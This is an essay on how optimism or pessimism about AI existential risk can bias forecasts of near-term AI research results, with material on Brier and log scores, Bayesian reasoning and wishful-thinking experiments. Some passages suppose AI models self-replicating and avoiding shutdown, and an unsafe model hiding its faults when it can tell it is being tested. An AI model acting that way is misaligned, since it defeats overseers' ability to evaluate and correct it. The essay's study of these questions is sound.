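# How optimism about existential risk can bias forecasts of near-term AI research

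## Risk views and near-term forecasts

People who work on or write about artificial intelligence often forecast both near-term results, such as a model's score on a mathematics test next year, and whether the technology will one day destroy humanity. Their view of the existential risk can affect their near-term forecasts. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may, partly for that reason, expect next year's safety experiment to turn out well. This may be good reasoning, since the two questions are connected, or it may be bias.

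A *risk view* is a person's general judgement of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People often state it as a single probability, called p(doom). Studies define catastrophe differently, so a person could give them different answers without changing their mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) counted extinction, and also any collapse that begins before 2100 and holds the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could include a future where billions of people live on without any say in it. Wording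 also seems to affect the answers. The survey's median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, but 10% when other respondents were asked only about the case where humans fail to control AI, even though that case is included in the first question and so can't be more likely.

A *near-term research question* is a question about AI research, or about the people who do it, that will have an observable answer within a few years. Benchmark scores are the simplest case. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, the median forecast for 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent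 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

Forecasters can ask questions of the same form about safety experiments. One example is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, will report by 2030 that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants a similar question. Other questions concern what researchers believe. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave survey respondents a summary of the alignment problem, the worry that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. A forecaster can predict what that share will be in a later survey and check the prediction against the results.

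### Optimism about risk and optimism about progress

A *risk optimist* assigns a low probability to existential catastrophe from AI, and a *risk pessimist* assigns a high one. Either may expect AI to progress quickly or slowly.

A person can consistently expect fast AI progress and low existential risk, or slow progress and high risk, although popular discussion tends to pair fast progress with high risk. Consider two hypothetical forecasters, Ines and Tomas. Ines expects AI to do most scientific research by 2030. She puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.5%, because she thinks developers will find the faults in their systems while the faults are still easy to fix. Tomas thinks AI will need another forty years to get that far. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, because he doubts that anyone will have learned to control such systems even by then, and he expects governments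 to react too late.

Forecasters can also be pessimistic about AI progress but optimistic about risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the generalist forecasters as "more pessimistic" than the subject experts about AI benchmarks, because they gave lower probabilities to the high scores that models later reached. The same generalists gave a much lower probability to human extinction caused by AI than the AI experts did. A reader who sees only the word "pessimistic" could easily assume that the generalists were more worried about risk than the experts.

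Optimism about existential risk and optimism about the speed of AI progress are separate but related. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven people concerned about it, chosen because the two groups disagreed. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their probabilities of existential catastrophe by the same date were 0.12% and 20%. Despite their similar capability forecasts, the groups differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, with a median of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Anyone who compares the forecasts of risk optimists and risk pessimists therefore has to ask about speed as well, or they will attribute to risk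 views a difference that comes from expectations about progress.

A person can also be a risk optimist without being cheerful, or the reverse. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### How forecasters keep score

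A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen as a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.8 (80%) chance that a model will pass a given test by December. A single result cannot show that the number was wrong, because events with a probability of 80% fail to happen one time in five. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, over many forecasts, events happen about as often as they predict, so that events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. If half of all events happen, someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts do not show which events are more likely. A useful forecaster also needs what *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls discrimination, which means consistently giving higher probabilities to the outcomes that occur than to those that do not.

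The *Brier score* rewards both. It is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the model passes the test, the 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and announces *f*. Their expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *f*, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so they do best by announcing *p*. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Some natural-looking rules lack it. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the example of a score equal to the probability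 that the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Under that rule, a person who believes the probability is 60% does best by announcing 100%.

The *logarithmic score* is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below zero. If the model passes, the 80% forecast scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22. The two rules differ most on confident forecasts that turn out wrong. The worst Brier score on a single question is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset.

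Neither score records the direction of an error, so a forecaster who always guesses too low can get the same average score as one who always guesses too high. This limits their use in testing whether a forecaster is biased in one direction.

Scores like these identify *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. The term comes from research led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports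 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a standard set of questions in July 2026, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

This kind of forecasting skill has carried over poorly to AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Todd counts this solution among the advances in mathematics that almost nobody predicted.

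### Why a risk view gets almost no feedback

Missing a benchmark forecast is unpleasant, but it helps the forecaster find mistakes. Todd's early forecasts were too low, and the misses showed that Todd had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step. On the curve that such scores tend to follow, that rise is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected this by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

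A p(doom) gets no comparable test. If a catastrophe happens, probably nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If none has happened by 2100, the median sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, who gave a 0.12% chance of catastrophe, would have a Brier score of about 0.000001, and the median concerned participant, who gave 20%, would have 0.04. A single benchmark question that resolved "yes" would produce a gap three times as large between two people who had said 80% and 60%. Survival would not refute the concerned participant, who had given it an 80% chance, and it is only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptic's view.

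Asking more questions does not solve the problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates the probability of any event rarer than that. For a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better, an evaluator would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that inflated risk estimates can go undetected indefinitely. They add that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates very heavily, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to overestimate. For extinction, nobody would survive to impose that penalty, so scoring is no more able to correct a risk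 optimist whose estimate is far too low than a risk pessimist whose estimate is far too high.

Near-term events could still provide some indirect feedback, if people agreed on what those events would imply. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants consider about 250 ideas for questions, most resolving by 2030, whose answers ought to change people's minds about catastrophe. The METR question was the best they found for bringing the two sides together. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, they expected its answer to narrow the gap to about 21.5.

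### What people do with near-term forecasts

Near-term forecasts guide decisions even when nobody writes them down. A laboratory that expects a monitoring method to fail will not spend a year on it. A funder who expects researchers to accept a safety concern without prompting has little reason to fund efforts to persuade them. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argues that policymakers already rely on implicit forecasts. Stating those forecasts openly, he says, gives people something definite to disagree with, as regular surveys of inflation expectations have done for decades. Alexander expects that if AI forecasts became reliable, they would quickly be used in decisions about AI policy and grants, because many people in AI safety already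 take forecasting seriously.

People also use near-term forecasts to decide whose risk view to trust, since the risk views themselves cannot be scored for decades. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probability forecasts partly by arguing that they show who is consistently right about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge risk views, but in its 2022 tournament accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good short-term record would not justify trusting a forecaster's risk view in any case. They argue that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land.

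That comparison is too harsh, because AI benchmarks are more closely related to AI catastrophe than elections are to aliens. But benchmarks bear mostly on how fast AI improves, which is only one part of the question. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but denies that this settles whether AI will transform the world. Over the past two years, a forecaster could predict benchmark results well simply by expecting fast progress. Ines would have a good record and Tomas a poor one, but that would be weak evidence about which of them is right about catastrophe.

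Ines gives a 10% chance that METR will report by 2030 that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and Tomas gives 35%. Ines expects much faster progress, which should make such a report more likely, so the gap probably comes from their different views of risk. Tomas believes that AI systems will tend to escape control, which gives him a reason to expect testers to see it happen. But Ines might be giving a low number because she would hate to see that report, and Tomas a high one because it would prove him right. Scoring the two forecasts in 2030 won't show which explanation is correct, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Someone who has only the two numbers and has to act on one of them would want to know whether either forecaster is biased.

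## When a risk view should affect a near-term forecast

Ines's and Tomas's forecasts on the METR question differ by 25 percentage points. Their risk views could justify some of that gap. If catastrophes tend to follow early warnings, anyone who expects a catastrophe should expect more warnings too. The rules of probability limit the size of this effect.

### The justified difference

Call the near-term outcome X, and let *w* be a forecaster's probability of existential catastrophe. Let *a* be the chance of X in worlds that end in catastrophe, and *b* its chance in all other worlds. The forecaster's probability of X must then be

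P(X) = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

Suppose two people have risk views *w*₁ and *w*₂ but agree on *a* and *b*. Their forecasts should then differ by (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*a* − *b*), which is the *justified difference*. If X is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe follows, *a* equals *b*, and they should give the same forecast however much they disagree about catastrophe. Because *a* and *b* are probabilities, they can't differ by more than 1, so the forecasts should never be further apart than the risk views.

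Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary example, about as informative as the best question they found for a typical participant. A concerned forecaster puts catastrophe at 25% and some event at 20%. If the event happens, they will lower their probability of catastrophe to 6.2%. If it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. The event is therefore good news, such as a breakthrough in controlling AI. Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of catastrophe given the event into the chance of the event given catastrophe, yields

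*a* = 0.20 × 0.062 / 0.25 ≈ 0.05

*b* = 0.20 × 0.938 / 0.75 ≈ 0.25.

The good news comes in about 5% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and 25% of the others. Someone who accepts those figures but puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% should forecast 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.25, or about 25%. The concerned forecaster, who puts the risk at 25%, said 20%. A 250-fold difference in their risk views therefore justifies a difference of only about five percentage points in their forecasts.

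The matching example for a sceptic allows a wider gap. This sceptic puts catastrophe at 1% and a piece of bad news at 20%. The news would raise the sceptic's risk estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. These figures make *a* about 67% and *b* about 20%, so someone with the same *a* and *b* who puts catastrophe at 25% should forecast the news at 31%, eleven points above the sceptic.

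Ines puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% and Tomas puts it at 30%. With the *a* and *b* from the sceptic's example, that difference should separate their forecasts by 14 points. For it to explain the full 25-point gap between their forecasts, METR would have to issue its report in about 94% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and in fewer than 10% of the rest. Tomas can't easily believe that, because he expects slow progress, so most of the catastrophes he fears would come long after 2030, and in many of those worlds METR would not have issued the report by then.

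The numbers *a* and *b* describe what X is evidence of, which may differ from what X causes. Rosenberg and colleagues use regulation as an example. A new law might make AI safer and still be more common in worlds that end in catastrophe, because governments might pass it only after AI had begun to look dangerous. A forecaster who becomes more worried on hearing of the law need not think the law is harmful.

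### When forecasters have different models of AI

The formula assumes that both people accept the same *a* and *b*, and real opponents often don't. On the METR question, the median forecast in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues was 25% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. The groups' median conditional forecasts imply an *a* of about 27% and a *b* of 24% for the concerned participants, and an *a* of 9% and a *b* of 1% for the sceptics. These figures are rough, since each median may come from a different person. But with either group's *a* and *b*, the difference in risk views would justify a gap of at most about two points, and the actual gap was 24. Nearly all of that gap comes from *b*, because the groups disagree about how often testers will find such abilities in worlds where no catastrophe follows. A difference in p(doom) cannot by itself explain that disagreement.

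A third belief might link a risk view to a near-term forecast. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether training generalises well, so that an AI that behaves well on its training examples also behaves well elsewhere. They agree that if training generalises badly, the risk of catastrophe is 30% and a planned experiment has an 80% chance of finding hidden misbehaviour. If training generalises well, those figures are 2% and 20%. One researcher gives bad generalisation a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. The first should then put the risk of catastrophe at about 27% and the experiment's chance of finding misbehaviour at 74%. The second should put them at about 5% and 26%.

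The forecasts are 48 points apart, more than twice the gap between the risk views, and neither researcher has made a reasoning error. If the second researcher had accepted the first one's *a* and *b*, the justified difference between their forecasts would have been less than two points. But their beliefs about training give them different values of *a* and *b*. Those beliefs are a *common cause* of the risk views and the forecasts, so the two are correlated even though neither influences the other.

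Beliefs about takeoff speed, meaning how abruptly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, can have the same effect. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Christiano also gave a 30% chance to a "hard", or abrupt, takeoff, and expected to raise it to perhaps 50% if an AI won gold. By Bayes' rule, these numbers imply a 13% chance of gold if takeoff is hard and a 6% chance if it isn't. Someone who was certain of a hard takeoff but otherwise agreed with Christiano should therefore have said 13%, so the dispute over takeoff could account for up to two thirds of the gap between the two forecasts.

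Yudkowsky is also much more pessimistic about catastrophe than Christiano, who put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, according to *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*. Someone who saw only their risk views and Olympiad forecasts could easily mistake an argument about takeoff for bias.

The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, traces its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor to its expectation that AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth, as they explain in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two sides wrote together. Consistent members of the two schools would answer many near-term questions differently, whatever they hoped or feared.

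A forecaster who argues that a risk view and a near-term forecast share a common cause has to show how that cause bears on the question being forecast. Epoch AI points out that people who expect human-level AI to arrive late may still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. It gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects such AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 did tend to forecast higher scores, but they were about as accurate as the others. A forecaster with long timelines who predicts a low score therefore needs a reason beyond those timelines.

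The influence can also run from the near-term forecast to the risk view. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who agree that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. One gives that growth a 1% chance and the other 44%, so they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Their risk views differ because their economic forecasts do, but they would look like an optimist and a pessimist whose attitudes had affected those forecasts.

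Some apparent disagreements about *a* and *b* come from the wording of the question. When forecasters are asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a pessimist may picture a system that defeats a powerful government's attempts to turn it off, while an optimist may picture a harmless incident that only technically counts as a "yes". Each may then give a sensible forecast for a different event.

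### How the same evidence can push people apart

People's beliefs may not converge even after years of reading the same research. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) explains why. Belief polarization happens when two people with opposing beliefs see the same data and both become more confident in their own. Many psychologists had treated it as plainly irrational.

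Jern and colleagues give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the better player, even though both reason correctly.

Suppose two people agree on how the relevant factors are connected and how likely each result is in each situation. If every other factor affects the data only through the hypothesis, the two must change their minds in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if a third factor, such as who is playing white in the chess example, affects the data by another route and they have different beliefs about it.

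Suppose a model completes a long safety test without a fault. Ines and Tomas agree that a safe model would have a 60% chance of doing this. They also agree that an unsafe model would have a 90% chance if it could tell that it was being tested, because it would hide its faults, and a 10% chance if it couldn't. Ines thinks there is only a 10% chance that an unsafe model could tell, so she gives an unsafe model an 18% chance of a faultless test. She therefore considers the result more than three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, which makes her more confident that the model is safe. Tomas thinks there is an 80% chance that an unsafe model could tell, so he gives an unsafe model a 74% chance of a faultless test. Because that is higher than the 60% for a safe model, the result makes him slightly more worried.

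The same analysis casts doubt on a famous finding. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one indicating that it deters crime and one that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Jern and colleagues show that this could be rational if each participant thought that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. A participant could then attribute the unwelcome study to the researchers' bias and discount it. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out this reasoning, not that the participants used it.

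They also tested whether people polarize when they should. They gave 417 people information about how common four diseases were, then two conflicting test results for a patient. For some participants, the right response was to become more confident in their first diagnosis. When the experimenters prompted them to consider which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of these participants became more confident, against 22% of a control group for whom the tests should have changed nothing. Without the prompt, the most common response was to become less certain. People seem to follow the rational pattern to some extent, but many don't.

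Different background beliefs can't justify every kind of polarization. *Rational Polarization* explains that standard Bayesian assumptions require people's current opinion to match their estimate of the opinion they will rationally hold later. If they can predict which way their opinion will move, they should have moved it already. Predictable polarization is therefore never rational on the standard view, though Dorst rejects those assumptions and argues that some of it is. Jern and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a gambler becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin lands on red, black or green.

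Tomas can check whether he is making the gambler's mistake. By his numbers, a safe model has a 40% chance of showing some faults and an unsafe one has a 26% chance, so if a spotless record worries him, a record with faults should reassure him. He is making the mistake if both results would worry him.

### A test for risk-view bias

*Risk-view bias* is the influence of a risk view on a forecast beyond the justified difference. It shows up in forecasters' *signed errors*. A signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Ines gives an event a 10% chance, her signed error will be +0.9 if it happens and −0.1 if it doesn't. If 10% is the right probability given what she knows, her expected signed error is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

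If forecasters use all their information well, nothing they know should predict whether their forecasts will be too high or too low, because they would already have corrected for it. That includes their own views on existential risk.

Suppose Ines, an optimist about existential risk, and Tomas, a pessimist, forecast whether each of 100 alarming results from safety research will appear. Ines gives each one a 10% chance and Tomas gives each one 35%. If 18 of the results appear, Ines's forecasts are too low by an average of 8 percentage points and Tomas's are too high by 17. If only 10 appear, Ines's average error is zero and Tomas's forecasts are too high by 25 points.

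Their average errors differ by 25 points in both cases because they answered the same questions. The results show only how much of that gap is due to each of them. The gap may not all be bias, because someone who reasons perfectly from a mistaken risk view will carry part of that mistake into every related forecast. With the *a* and *b* from the sceptic's example, the justified difference is 14 points. The other 11 points need another explanation, which could be a common cause or risk-view bias.

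A fair objection to this test is that one resolved question cannot show bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, call it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate bias from random error in forecasts of one event. In the Olympiad bet, for example, AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. But Yudkowsky had given the event only twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of two at most. Christiano had also written in advance that the question mainly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

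The objection is weaker when there are many questions. If Ines's 10% forecasts were right and the questions were independent, there would be only about a 1% chance of getting 18 or more of the 100 results. With ten questions, two alarming results would be unremarkable. But real questions are seldom independent. A single strong model can settle dozens of them in the same direction, so 100 questions about one year may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve this problem. A thousand people's answers to one question could show that risk views predict forecasts, but not which forecasts were wrong.

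### Noise, ignorance and honest mistakes

Forecasters can make large errors without being biased. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. An ignorant forecaster, who knows nothing about the tosses, says 25% every time. Each forecast misses by at least 25 percentage points, but the signed errors average zero. A noisy forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first toss of the game, and says 0% or 50% depending on the result. These forecasts vary with irrelevant information, but they still average 25%. A biased forecaster, who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, says 36% every time, which is too high on average.

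Ines might score badly if she knew little about METR's work or gave different answers on different days, but her risk view still wouldn't predict whether her forecasts were too high or too low.

A sincere but mistaken belief is harder to distinguish from risk-view bias. The forecaster who thinks the coin favours heads may have no hopes or fears about how it lands. Satopää and colleagues count any systematic error as bias, but an error is risk-view bias only if the risk view causes it. The generalists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were risk optimists who underestimated benchmark scores. Their risk views would therefore help to predict their errors, but a sincere belief that AI would progress slowly could have produced both the optimism and the errors.

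The pattern of a forecaster's errors across questions can help to distinguish a mistaken view of AI's speed from risk-view bias. Someone who wrongly expects slow progress will underestimate both welcome and unwelcome abilities, such as finding new medicines and breaking into computer systems. A risk optimist with risk-view bias will expect too much good news and too little bad news. A fair test would therefore ask about both welcome and unwelcome developments, and compare people who expect AI to progress at the same speed.

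This comparison can still miss some bias. Someone who can't bear the thought of catastrophe might believe in slow takeoff because it implies that the risk is low, and then correctly derive every near-term forecast from that belief. Their views would be just as consistent as those of someone who believed in slow takeoff first and concluded from it that the risk was low. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to change what people want to be true without changing their evidence.

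## Hope, fear and the probability of an outcome

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether wanting an outcome changes people's forecasts of it, often by offering a small prize if it happens. The forecasts in these experiments were about card draws, darts and trivia contests, not AI, so any conclusion about Ines and Tomas is an extrapolation.

### Wishing, not knowing and pretending

*Desirability bias* means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one doesn't. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007), a review of the research, distinguishes it from optimism in general. Someone may underestimate their own chance of getting a disease because they know little about its causes, whatever they wish were true. Similarly, a risk optimist who expects a safety method to work may simply not know how often such methods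 fail.

A correlation between hopes and forecasts isn't enough to show that hope biases forecasts. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking may explain this, but what voters knew about a candidate could have shaped both their preference and their forecast. Some may also have come to prefer the candidate they thought would win.

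Krizan and Windschitl also exclude outcomes that the forecaster can influence. A runner who badly wants to win a race will train harder, which makes winning more likely, so the runner is right to raise the forecast. This is partly true of a researcher who forecasts the result of their own project. Ines and Tomas, however, can't influence what METR will report.

People may announce probabilities they don't believe. A company might exaggerate the chance that its safety method will work in order to reassure customers, and a campaigner might exaggerate the chance that it will fail in order to get attention. This strategic exaggeration differs from desirability bias, in which the forecaster believes the probability they give.

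### Cards, beads and darts

In a 1951 experiment by Marks, children drew cards from packs containing a known share of picture cards. Before each draw, they said whether they expected a picture. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Adults showed a much smaller effect in a 1953 version, where 61% expected the marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

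Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 later samples of adults who made yes-or-no predictions in games of chance. The odds that people would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they didn't. For example, if half of a group predicted a card when they didn't want it, about 69% would predict it when they did. But in nine samples where people stated a probability or their confidence, the average effect of wanting an outcome was almost exactly zero.

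One explanation is that people who know half the cards are marked can answer "50%" when asked for a probability. If they have to say yes or no, the pack gives them no reason to favour either answer, so they can choose the one they hope for. Consistent with this, the effect tended to be largest for half-marked packs. By analogy, asking people whether a safety method will pass a test may invite more wishful thinking than asking how likely it is to pass.

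Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, tested whether people rate an outcome as more probable when they want it to happen, and mostly failed to find this bias. In their first four experiments, people saw a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one colour at random. They gave no higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In the next two, people read stories about rivals, such as firms bidding for a contract. Making one rival more appealing had no effect on readers' estimates, but promising them a prize if that rival won had a slight effect. In the last experiment, some people would win a prize if the Dow Jones share index moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others would win if it didn't. The first group did not rate such a move as more likely than the second group did.

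Bar-Hillel and Budescu conclude that desire, where it has any effect, influences which evidence comes to mind, not what probability people infer from given evidence. A 1999 experiment by Klein fits this conclusion. People judged which of two contestants would win a dot-estimation game, and would get $15 if a particular one won. The prize affected their judgements only if they had first seen a contestant win a round, which gave them some evidence to interpret hopefully.

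Across five experiments with contests and other realistic outcomes, Krizan and Windschitl found that people's wishes had a small average effect on their forecasts, 0.20 standard deviations. If forecasts of a safety result had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of that size would separate people with opposite wishes by four points. In the earlier example, the justified difference left 11 of the 25 points between Ines and Tomas unexplained, and four points would account for fewer than half of those 11.

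Results also vary a lot around the average. When Price divided people into arbitrary teams for a darts contest, they gave their own side a chance of winning 3 to 10 points higher than their opponents gave it. Krizan and Windschitl ran a similar contest with trivia questions and found that people were too optimistic about their teammates on easy topics but too pessimistic on hard ones. They seem to have thought mainly about how well their teammate would do, and forgotten that the opponent would find the questions easy or hard too.

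### Football fans

A small prize may not make people care much about an outcome, so Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied fans of American professional football, who already cared. They asked fans to predict each week's games during the 17-week 2008 season, and analysed the 386 who answered at least 14 of the weekly surveys. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and could see their earnings on a website.

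Every week, the fans predicted a win for their favourite team at least 60% of the time, although those teams won exactly half of their games. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. As the season went on, the fans got better at predicting which games their team would win, but they still expected too many wins overall.

The bias was largest when the result was most uncertain. When the bookmakers' odds gave a team a 50% chance, its fans picked it about 70% of the time. This doesn't mean they believed it had a 70% chance, because someone who thinks a team has a 55% chance should pick it every time. But the fans' predicted margins were also biased, and a habit of picking their own team when in doubt would not explain that.

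Massey and colleagues could not assign people a favorite team, so fans may have differed from other forecasters in ways besides wanting their team to win. Controlling for each team's strength and how well people knew the team reduced the effect from 19 percentage points to 16. Fans were also more likely to predict a win in weeks when they wanted it more, which would be hard to explain by a fixed difference between fans and other people.

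In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) tested whether fans were only pretending to expect a win, out of loyalty. They offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly picking the winner of one game. Among fans whose own team was playing, 81.0% picked it for $5 and 75.7% for $50, a difference that could be due to chance. They then looked only at the 313 people whose answers to four further questions, such as how surprised they would be if their pick lost, indicated that they believed their prediction. The bias was weaker in this group but still clear, so most fans believed their predictions, though a few may have been pretending.

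Researchers who have spent years arguing about AI risk may care about a safety result as much as a fan cares about a game. They also get less feedback than the fans did, since few kinds of safety experiment produce a clear result every week. But a researcher's reputation is more likely than a fan's to depend on accurate forecasts. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Markets in other people's goals

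People can also be too hopeful on someone else's behalf. On the prediction site Manifold, users trade play money on yes-or-no questions, and the price of "yes" serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Some users open markets about their own plans, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these markets with markets about outside events. The personal questions resolved "yes" 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, against 0.9 points for markets about outside events created by other users. Between markets of the two kinds at the same price, the difference was 2.2 points.

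The error came largely from other traders. Nearly all markets opened at 50%. On the first day, other traders lowered the price of outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the price of people's goals by only 0.8 points, even though people achieved those goals less than half the time.

This overpricing looks like traders sharing the hopes of the person they are betting on. The 294 markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as an illness or a relapse, had almost no overpricing, which fits that explanation. But Chen and colleagues suggest that a stranger, who knows little about the person beyond the stated goal, may treat the goal as evidence that the person will achieve it. Illnesses and relapses are also fairly rare, so even a trader with no feelings about the person would price them low.

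Traders who had dealt with the person before picked the winning side no more often than strangers did. They might have been more biased if the bias came from sharing the person's hopes, and should have been more accurate if it came from a lack of information. Chen and colleagues conclude that their data can't show which explanation is right. That would take an experiment that varied how much observers cared about the person while giving them all the same information.

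The same uncertainty would apply if a safety team announced that it planned to have a monitoring method pass an outside test by the spring. An observer who gives the plan a 70% chance may share the team's hope, or may know nothing except the plan. If risk optimists and risk pessimists were equally ignorant of how such plans usually turn out, both groups' forecasts would be too optimistic, but they wouldn't show bias from views about risk.

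### How fear can raise a forecast

People sometimes give high probabilities to outcomes they dread, whereas desirability bias alone would lead them to give low ones. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, describes an experiment in which people put a number on phrases such as "a slight chance". Among those who thought they were equally likely to get skin cancer and an upset stomach, "a slight chance" meant a higher probability when it referred to skin cancer.

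Weber explains this by *asymmetric loss*, which means that errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. Someone who underestimates their risk of cancer may miss the check-up that would have saved them, while someone who overestimates it has a few unnecessary check-ups and is then relieved. Someone unsure of the probability therefore has a reason to lean towards the less harmful mistake.

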